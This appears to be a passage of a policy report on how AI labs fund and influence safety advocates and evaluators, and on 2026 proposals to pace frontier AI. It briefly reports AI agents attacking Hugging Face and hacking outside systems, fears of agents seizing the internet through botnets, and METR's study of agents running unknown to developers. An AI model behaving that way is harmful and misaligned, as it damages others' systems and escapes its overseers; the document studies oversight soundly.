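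The two labs still spend less on lobbying than older technology companies. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Lobbying totals also don't show what a company asked for. OpenAI's second-quarter filing covered copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity and privacy, and Anthropic began the year in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Anthropic also gave $40 million during the year to a group that wants more regulation, over 11 times what it spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year. So Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, plainly overstated the case when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

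### Would advocates have been outspent without Anthropic?

Anthropic said in February that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while "vast resources" went to groups that opposed AI regulation. Leading the Future, one of those groups, had raised more than $50 million by the end of 2025, before Anthropic gave anything.

But this argument conflicts with the company's assurance that its money would not be spent on elections. If that condition worked as intended, Anthropic's gifts did nothing to match Leading the Future's campaign spending. They could have helped only by freeing other donors' money for campaigns, which would make the condition partly cosmetic. Anthropic could reasonably reply that public education also needs money, but then it was not protecting candidates like Bores from attack.

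By mid-2026 advocates also had other sources of money. Anthropic had provided only a quarter of the $80 million that Public First Action said it had raised by June. Curi (2026) reports that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on races in both parties by mid-October, a total that probably includes much of Public First Action's spending. Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by technology workers, had raised $11.7 million. It announced $1.2 million of advertising against two Republicans and a Democrat backed by Leading the Future, according to *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi 2026).

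Some donors gave in response to the industry's campaign. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi he donated because he feared politicians would keep quiet if a "deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity" might target them. He gave to candidates in both parties who seemed open to taking AI risks seriously.

So advocates could have run a large campaign without Anthropic's corporate gifts, though with less money for public education. It is much less clear that they could have done so without donations from lab employees. Public First Action says it has received donations from employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Curi names an OpenAI researcher among the individual donors. Leicht, in *The Flood*, expects many more donors like these, because Anthropic and OpenAI employees who care about safety will become very rich when their companies go public. These donors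 can disagree with their employers, as the revolt over Brockman's gift showed. But they can give more as the companies they want the government to restrain become more valuable.

### Whose idea of safety?

Anthropic's supporters say that the company is paying for a campaign to regulate itself, which few companies do. The money is a costly signal, but a weak one. The Campaign Legal Center values Anthropic at close to $1 trillion, so $40 million is about 0.004% of its value, like a household with $100,000 giving away $4. The political consequences may have been more serious. Curi reports that allies of President Trump had opened a new line of attack against Anthropic and some safety advocates, although the company's quarrel with the administration began before either gift.

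Some critics think Anthropic would profit from the rules. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, told Earle that "you get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors". But the RAISE Act, like SB 53, would mainly hinder large competitors such as OpenAI and Google.

Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues instead that big business does not need to capture AI regulation because it created the regulation in the first place. This argument fits SB 53, which resembles Anthropic's 2024 letter, better than it fits the RAISE Act, because Bores's original bill was stricter than anything Anthropic had endorsed.

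The company's money also makes it easy for opponents to dismiss safety as a commercial interest. White told Michigan Public that the fight between the networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". This can hurt even an advocate funded entirely by others, since a legislator may assume that anyone asking for audits is helping one lab against another. Earle reported, in an article first published in the *New York Post*, that some members of Congress already suspected a disguised power grab.

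A related worry is that Anthropic will gain a say over which candidates and bills count as pro-safety. Such a choice can matter a lot, as in New York, where Public First put about $15 million behind Bores although his main rival also campaigned on AI safety. Public First had a good reason to prefer Bores, who had got a safety law through the legislature, and no public evidence shows that Anthropic made the decision. The choice suggests that Public First has a little independence from Anthropic, which had not endorsed Bores's original bill, although it supported the weaker version that became law. A harder test of that independence would come if Anthropic opposed a safety bill in Congress and Public First had to decide whether to campaign for it.

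## How safety groups depend on labs for money, staff and access

Groups that stay out of elections also face doubts about their independence. Many organisations that study AI risk, advise governments or grade the labs have donors who own part of a lab, employees who used to work at one, or research they can do only with a lab's permission. Most of these ties are public, and many began innocently. Until a few years ago only a small community took AI catastrophe seriously, and its members funded the research, staffed the non-profits and founded some of the companies.

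### Donors who own part of a lab

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is probably the largest funder of work on catastrophic risk from AI. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2017 it gave OpenAI, then purely a non-profit, $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two OpenAI researchers who also advised Open Philanthropy, shared a house with Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

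The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, led the investment, and Moskovitz and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt took part. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, now Anthropic's president, and joined the company in 2025. Early that year Moskovitz reportedly moved Anthropic shares worth about $500 million into a non-profit vehicle so that he would not profit personally, though his giving could still grow if Anthropic prospers.

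Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute and is the main backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports many safety groups. In March 2023 he signed the institute's open letter asking every lab, including Anthropic, to pause. His signature is evidence that his investment in Anthropic does not lead him to steer campaigners away from anything that would hurt it, but the evidence is modest because he would have lost money only if the labs had complied.

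Anthropic's employees may soon matter more as donors than its early investors. The company listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, put its market value at about $1.76 trillion after the first day, before it slid towards $1 trillion. In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that staff had pledged shares worth billions, which the company would match. At a valuation of $1 trillion, an employee with 0.01% of Anthropic owns $100 million in shares. By donating half, that one person could direct more money than Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI in 2017.

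These gifts will make safety groups less dependent on Coefficient Giving, which is healthy. But even before any money arrives, a group may be wary of offending potential donors who are proud of their employer. If a donor keeps their Anthropic shares and gives a little each year, every future grant from them also depends on the share price. The recipient has no such interest in the price if the donor sells the shares at once and gives the cash.

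OpenAI's controlling non-profit also owns very valuable shares in the company. In October 2025 it promised to spend $25 billion on health and on making society more resilient to AI, far more than safety groups have ever had.

### Money from the companies

Labs pay for some outside safety research. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, a trade body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded that summer, announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million for independent researchers. Jaan Tallinn, Eric Schmidt and two foundations contributed along with the companies. Pooling the money reduces any single company's influence over a researcher, but the companies share an interest in avoiding findings that would embarrass them all.

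The best-documented failure to disclose a lab's support involved FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. Epoch AI, a research non-profit that Open Philanthropy helped to fund, released it in November 2024, when the best models solved under 2% of the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support. Many of the mathematicians had not known that OpenAI had paid for the problems, or that it had access to most of them and their solutions.

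Tamay Besiroglu, a leader at Epoch, admitted the following month that this was a mistake. The contract had prevented Epoch from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and he thought Epoch should have negotiated harder. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch was keeping a separate set that OpenAI could not see. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%. The released model differed from the one OpenAI had announced, used less computing power, and faced a revised set of problems, so the score doesn't prove cheating. But Epoch had accepted terms that kept its contributors from judging the conflict of interest for themselves, and those terms benefited OpenAI when it announced its result.

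### People who change sides

Specialists move between labs, non-profits and government. Paul Christiano left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021. He later became a trustee of the body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, but left in 2024 to lead safety work at the US AI Safety Institute. Beth Barnes, another former OpenAI researcher, built the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team, which became METR. Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. Jade Leung went from OpenAI to a senior post at the British government's equivalent institute.

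Governments and non-profits could hardly evaluate frontier models without hiring such people. The drawback is harder to observe, because an evaluator who hopes to work at a lab one day may soften a judgement without noticing. METR promises on its *Careers* page that its base salaries are competitive with those at top labs, but a non-profit cannot match the labs' shares, which have been easy to value since November.

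Former employees can also become strong critics of a lab. Nolan reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September over safety, addressed protesters outside its headquarters on the day of the listing, which suggests he did not intend to return to the company.

### The Horizon fellows

Funders of AI safety work also paid for staff inside government. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had helped to launch, was funding AI fellows on the House Science and Senate Commerce committees and in the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. Critics thought the fellows were part of a network that drew Congress's attention away from present harms and towards speculative catastrophes. They also thought the licensing that some in the network favoured would protect OpenAI and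 Anthropic, which had close ties to Open Philanthropy. Horizon denied steering its fellows' policy work.

Two months later Bordelon reported on another group of fellows, whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science had placed in the Senate to work on AI. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped pay for them. This tie was more direct because the companies would have to obey any resulting law. The association, like Horizon, said its funders did not choose the fellows.

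Congress relies on such fellowships because it employs few technical experts, and in 1995 it closed the office that advised it on technology. Without fellows, many members would get their technical advice from lobbyists. The reports showed who paid, which the public had good reason to know, but they did not trace any provision of a bill to a fellow acting for a donor. Congress never passed the licensing law that critics feared. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the dispute justified disclosure and further investigation but did not prove capture.

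### Why evaluators need permission

Anyone can pay to use a released model, but ordinary customer access is poorly suited to safety testing. The company's filters block many of the dangerous requests an evaluator would want to try, and its terms of service usually let it close the evaluator's account. In 2024 hundreds of researchers asked AI companies to promise not to punish safety testing done in good faith.

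Outsiders cannot test unreleased models without permission, and some of the most serious risks now arise inside the companies. In early 2026 METR studied whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without their developers' knowledge. It needed access to the companies' best internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and private information about how staff used and monitored them. No US agency could have ordered the companies to provide this.

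METR's access has improved a lot since its first tests of GPT-4 and Claude. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described those first tests as informal pilots and asked people not to call them audits.

| METR's work | The company's control over publication | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early tests of GPT-4 and Claude | Non-disclosure agreements gave METR no right to reveal findings | METR disclaimed any oversight role |
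| Pilot with four companies, February–March 2026 | No right to approve the report, but companies could redact their own information or withdraw silently | Some supporting details disappeared |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | Anthropic could veto or redact it | No redactions or changed conclusions |
| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could say that it had | Most of the strongest evidence removed |

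METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good relationships with companies had influenced both the pilot's design and smaller decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, as any careful editor might. Companies' ability to withdraw silently is a more serious problem, because readers of a report on four companies can't tell whether four or six originally agreed to take part.

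### The redacted assessment of Anthropic

In November METR published its estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks at the company and held about 15 interviews. That is roughly half a year's work for one person, at a company of more than 5,000 people.

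METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It based this estimate partly on an index of many benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

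METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so readers cannot check much of the reasoning. The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

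A safety advocate might well accept that reason, since a published guide to faster AI research would help every lab go faster. But a company would give the same reason if it wanted to protect its commercial position or avoid embarrassment, and outsiders can't tell these motives apart. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought METR was hinting at a stronger case than it could publish. METR was more cautious and wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company, which would let elected officials see the evidence without giving it to competitors.

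According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also cancelled part of the investigation halfway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. The cancellation may be more worrying than the redactions, because a company that calls itself safety-focused should want someone to verify that split. METR disclosed the cancellation and a possible conflict of interest: one of its staff had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. It said a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work.

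Anthropic had meanwhile offered wider access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that METR staff would become "embedded evaluators", outside assessors who work inside a lab with access like an employee's. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a report for a Japanese news site, describes the terms for six people. They cannot see customer data or privileged legal advice, and usually cannot see the internal design of the models. Anthropic cannot block publication, but it can demand redactions in agreed categories and has the final say on what falls within them. METR may tell the public what access it received.

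In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Nobody outside METR could repeat the November analysis with the evidence that Anthropic allowed METR to publish.

### The case against METR's independence

Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access. Gyges also doubted that an organisation of about 35 people could watch a company of thousands, and quoted METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR works in a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff.

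The argument about money is weaker. METR takes no cash from labs but accepts free tokens, the units in which labs sell the use of their models. Gyges estimated these were worth millions of dollars. He also traced $10 million of METR's funding to a programme at RAND, a research organisation, that Coefficient Giving had funded. He suspected an unspoken understanding that the money would end up at METR, though he conceded he couldn't prove it. The free tokens benefit METR, but it can hardly test a model without running it, and if it bought the tokens, it would be paying the companies it assesses.

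His objection about authority is much harder to answer. METR can tell the public that something is wrong, but it can't order Anthropic to fix it. It also knows that a hostile report might lead other companies to refuse it access, and it acknowledged in November that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

### Ideas that travel from labs into policy

Dependence can also affect which remedies a movement thinks of. Company-written safety frameworks are the obvious example. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and California law and the EU's Code of Practice now include versions of the idea.

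METR, then still part of the Alignment Research Center, was developing the idea of matching safeguards to measured capabilities at the same time as the labs, and promoted it within days of Anthropic's announcement. METR now says that it prototyped the idea and that many developers later adopted policies built on it. So a non-profit held the idea independently of Anthropic's commercial needs, although METR's founder came from OpenAI and METR hoped to work with the labs. Other advocates never accepted the idea. The campaign group ControlAI attacked such policies in October 2023 as a way to keep scaling while appearing responsible.

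How advocates respond when a lab abandons part of a shared idea is a good test of their independence. The early frameworks included promises to pause if safeguards fell behind, but the leading labs have since weakened or dropped those promises. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades the companies' conduct, the Future of Life Institute told Anthropic to reverse its change, and reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". These advocates had evidently not taken their demands from the companies, because they kept asking for the commitment after the companies had backed away from it.

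Experts in Wei and colleagues' study named talk of a race with China as a form of agenda-setting. National security officials were already warning of such a race before ChatGPT existed. A US government commission led by Schmidt concluded in March 2021 that America must win the technological competition with China, two months before he invested in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy gave $55 million in 2019 to launch a Georgetown University centre on security and emerging technology, which became an important source of research on China's AI.

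Many safety advocates support limits on selling advanced chips to China, as Anthropic does. Their own reason is that the limits may slow a dangerous competitor and make an agreement easier to enforce. Advocates who want an international halt have more reason to resist the argument for racing China, because it implies that China would never stop. The Future of Life Institute has kept inviting Chinese experts into its work, and one sits on its panel that grades the labs.

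### OpenAI's subpoenas

Labs can pressure groups that take none of their money. In 2025 OpenAI sent legal demands for documents to several non-profits that had criticised it. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) describes two that arrived in early August, one to Encode, the youth organisation that had co-sponsored SB 1047, and one to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, personally. A sheriff's deputy delivered them to Calvin at home during dinner. Encode was then campaigning for SB 53, and Calvin kept the full story private until the bill had passed.

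Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its conversion from a non-profit, and Encode had filed a brief that supported some of his arguments. Each side in an American lawsuit can demand evidence from outsiders. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* quotes a report that OpenAI asked for documents about any role Musk had played in founding Encode, and for Encode's communications with Musk or Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Calvin replied that no such documents existed. He said OpenAI had also asked for his private communications about SB 53.

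OpenAI's Jason Kwon denied any intimidation. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that he said Encode had sided with Musk early on, and that OpenAI wanted to know about conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He said it was standard procedure for a sheriff to deliver subpoenas. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only submitted comments on harmonising it with other standards.

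Kwon's explanation is reasonable for the questions about Musk's money, since a court would want to know if a rival had paid for an apparently independent brief. But the explanation doesn't show why OpenAI needed a campaigner's messages about a state safety bill. It also does little to explain OpenAI's request to The Midas Project, a small watchdog. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog, said OpenAI had asked for the group's communications with journalists, congressional offices and former OpenAI employees about the company's restructuring. Joshua Achiam, one of OpenAI's own leaders, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

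The demands did not silence either group. The Midas Project later accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, joined the seven-person panel for the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, which gave OpenAI a C. OpenAI could object that she had a grievance, though the index averages the panel's grades. The demands may still have discouraged other groups from criticising OpenAI, because even a group with nothing to hide has to find a lawyer, and a small one may decide that speaking out isn't worth the expense.

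### Does dependence change what groups do?

Studies of other industries give good reason to worry about safety groups' dependence on lab money. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews and found that 94% of those by authors with ties to the tobacco industry concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of the rest. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) found that company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies.

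*Hall of Mirrors* (Marianne Bertrand and colleagues, 2021) compared gifts from American corporate foundations with public comments on proposed federal rules. Soon after a company's foundation gave to a non-profit, the non-profit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company, and its comments more closely resembled the company's. The money may have changed some groups' views, or it may have helped groups that already agreed with the donor to comment more often. In both cases, the comments would look more independent to a regulator than they were.

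Most AI safety groups have weaker ties to labs than scientists had to the tobacco companies that paid them directly. METR, for example, has never taken cash from a lab. Donors can also influence research. Those who want to reduce the risk from AI, such as Moskovitz, could bias it towards alarm, because groups may find it easier to tell them that a danger is real than that it is small.

METR has criticised Anthropic several times despite its ties to the company. In May 2026 it wrote that Anthropic's report on the risks of automated AI research did not "adequately" support its conclusion, partly because the report's central staff survey was too small and badly framed (METR 2026). In October Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined another chapter. According to 春夏冬, they agreed that the risk was low,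 but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They doubted that Anthropic's method would have detected a high risk. They also recommended publishing four pieces of information that the company had withheld, some of which had made them more worried about sabotage than the public version would have.

The third criticism was the most serious. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for accelerating AI research. Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) before joining METR, said publicly that the threshold seemed to have been crossed. This would be surprising if the funder's former staff were protecting Anthropic.

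The Future of Life Institute's index is another counterexample, though a mixed one. It ranked Anthropic first, and Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor, co-founded the institute. But Anthropic earned only a C+ overall, with a D+ on existential safety, and drew criticism for "questionable military engagements". The index relies mostly on public material, so it can grade companies without their consent. It also gives credit for answering its survey, so companies can raise their scores by co-operating.

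These examples show that groups with ties to a lab can criticise it. They reveal less about the claims that groups decide not to make, because outsiders see only what a group publishes. A company can also tolerate criticism of its reasoning more easily than a campaign to halt its next model. Some groups reportedly feared signing the November 2026 statement against Anthropic. Their internal discussions would be better evidence of dependence than anything in METR's reports.

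### Safeguards that groups already use

METR accepts neither company money nor donations from employees of frontier labs, so it cannot benefit from the coming wave of share donations. Its money comes from foundations, individual donors and governments. Few evaluators are as strict. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly to evaluate its models and safeguards, and 春夏冬 reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. Anthropic says that a pooled fund or government should eventually pay evaluators, but that neither source of funding exists yet.

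Strong evidence supports changing who pays. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally a factory chose and paid its own pollution auditor, and auditors routinely reported illegal emissions as legal. The researchers assigned some auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report a violation as compliance, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. A fund for AI evaluators would probably work best if it also chose who inspected which lab.

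METR reveals when a company has redacted something important, while Epoch's contract had not allowed it to disclose its funding. METR still keeps some information confidential. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, which cover non-public relationships with labs and some information about funding. Staff may refer to an unreleased model only by a codename. This protects the access METR needs, but outsiders have to trust METR to reveal a conflict of interest when it matters.

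Britain's AI Security Institute has a government budget and its own specialists, and it also helps to fund METR. Public money removes the dependence on donors, but the government can still have its own interest in the industry. In February 2025, while the institute was testing Anthropic's models, Britain signed an agreement with the company to explore using AI in public services. The institute also depends on the labs to give it access to models before release.

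*Legal rights of access* would remove the need for a lab's permission. The EU already gives approved researchers a right to certain data from the largest online platforms. Its AI Office can now inspect general-purpose models without a company's consent, but the office's evaluation team is small and will need outside expertise. METR already advises the office under contract, so its staff could help officials inspect a company that METR relies on for access in its other work.

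## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI

In September 2026, Amodei published a plan to slow AI development, and METR's staff entered Anthropic under that plan. Less than seven months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind. By the end of November, Anthropic had delayed training its next model, and Amodei wanted a law that would let the government block unsafe models.

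### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, its first, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build them exceeded its ability to make them safe. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research centre GovAI, confirms that the promise covered development as well as release.

The promise already had an exception. Since October 2024, the policy had said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the risk publicly.

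Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise. It instead opens with recommendations for the whole industry, then sets out the company's own plans for a safety roadmap, risk reports and outside review. TIME reported that Anthropic would now delay development only if it both led the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

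Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the Greek myth, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows he will want to steer towards the Sirens. Similarly, a company makes a promise to pause while the temptation to continue is weak, so that the promise will still bind it when the temptation grows.

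Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one careful company paused alone. "The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", it wrote in a blog post quoted in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026). The company that paused would also lose its chance to do safety research on the most capable models. The industry had not reached the agreement about risks that Anthropic had hoped for in 2023.

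Critics replied that Anthropic had known about its competitors when it made the promise. If every lab will pause only when the others do, no lab will pause first. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told TIME that he feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment causes alarm. But he also saw the change as evidence that society was unprepared for AI's risks, which criticizes governments as much as Anthropic.

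Anthropic's argument is reasonable if its rivals would build equally dangerous models on the same schedule without it. Nobody has tested this, because no leading lab has stopped long enough to see how other labs or governments would respond. The argument also gives the company a strong reason to seek rules that would slow everyone at once. By late May, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times, according to Anthropic's published version history.

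### The staff letter of July

In June Anthropic suggested "a global coordination mechanism" that could slow or pause AI development. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the company gave few details but mentioned treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that the call was genuine and thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

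On 28 July, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) lists Amodei among the signatories, along with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan.

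The signatories wanted governments to have the option of a slowdown later, but the letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. That option would require ways to verify that a lab or a country had slowed. The letter was more specific than the one-sentence statement of 2023, but it set no date or level of danger at which the slowdown should begin. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, so their employees risked little by signing it.

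### Amodei's first essay

Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

He thought a more capable group of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He added that milder incidents had happened at Anthropic and elsewhere.

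He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier lab admits embedded evaluators, who check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to co-ordinate with authoritarian ones, including China, while maintaining controls on chip exports.

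Anthropic committed only to the first step, because the second required cooperation from its competitors and the third from governments. Competitors who agree among themselves to hold back a product may break antitrust law, so there was a real legal reason to ask for government help.

Amodei also explained why he had not wanted a pause in 2023. The models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so he thought researchers would have learned little about alignment from them. He called the models of 2026 "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believed an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

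Altman, Hassabis and Musk all backed the proposal, though in different terms. Their support committed them to little, because Amodei's second and third steps required nothing of a company until others had agreed. Hassabis, like Amodei, had suggested earlier in the year that no single company could slow down without government involvement. Musk had signed the 2023 pause letter and launched xAI four months later. Altman said in late September that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", but the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, and the delay would not slow research if the money came from them instead.

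### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies' signatories as Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

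The Accord describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into outside systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator should assess it independently. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company fixes any problems.

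The Accord mentions that governments might eventually turn these measures into law, but it creates no legal duty, and nothing in the four layers requires a company to slow down. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

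Basu also mentions a New York Times report published that day, which found that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team can't help much if executives ignore it. The board committee is supposed to deal with that problem, but its members will depend on the company for most of their information.

The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published some after meeting the six companies (now listed with SpaceX in place of xAI). Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will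 "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, quotes the White House as saying the controls will monitor models "around critical areas". A report on the Chinese news site ifeng notes that nobody had yet fully defined those areas. Each company will also hire its own auditor, as the Gujarat factories did before Duflo and her colleagues changed who chose and paid the auditors. The Accord may still help at companies that had no outside auditor before, and it gives campaigners a date on which to ask whether each company has hired one.

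### Amodei's second essay

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) offered an early outline of a federal law. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes much of the detail. The law would require companies to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and every frontier lab would have to admit embedded evaluators.

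The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one, and an agency could extend the wait substantially. The fifth principle is pacing itself. Amodei would have the government block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. This power would cover training and internal use as well as commercial release.

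Amodei had not asked for so much since his 2023 Senate testimony, which concerned tests before release. In 2024, Anthropic had told California that officials did not yet know enough to enforce safety standards before any harm had occurred. Amodei now wanted officials to be able to stop a model before its developer had trained it. He would presumably say that the danger had grown and that a federal agency would do the job better. Neither reason fully answers Anthropic's earlier objection, and Amodei still worried enough about arbitrary decisions to ask for a well-defined administrative process.

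He also rejected two protections that a company might want from a federal law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that the law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Companies that complied with it would also remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness. These positions make the outline harder to dismiss as an attempt to escape state laws. However, Amodei did not attach it to a bill, and legislators may offer Anthropic a weaker bill that pre-empts state laws.

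Amodei described three steps that Anthropic was taking without waiting for Congress. It had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text and other data.) It had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It would also wait 14 days after training any model "that advances the frontier of capabilities" before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable.

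In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training mainly to give itself time to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay.

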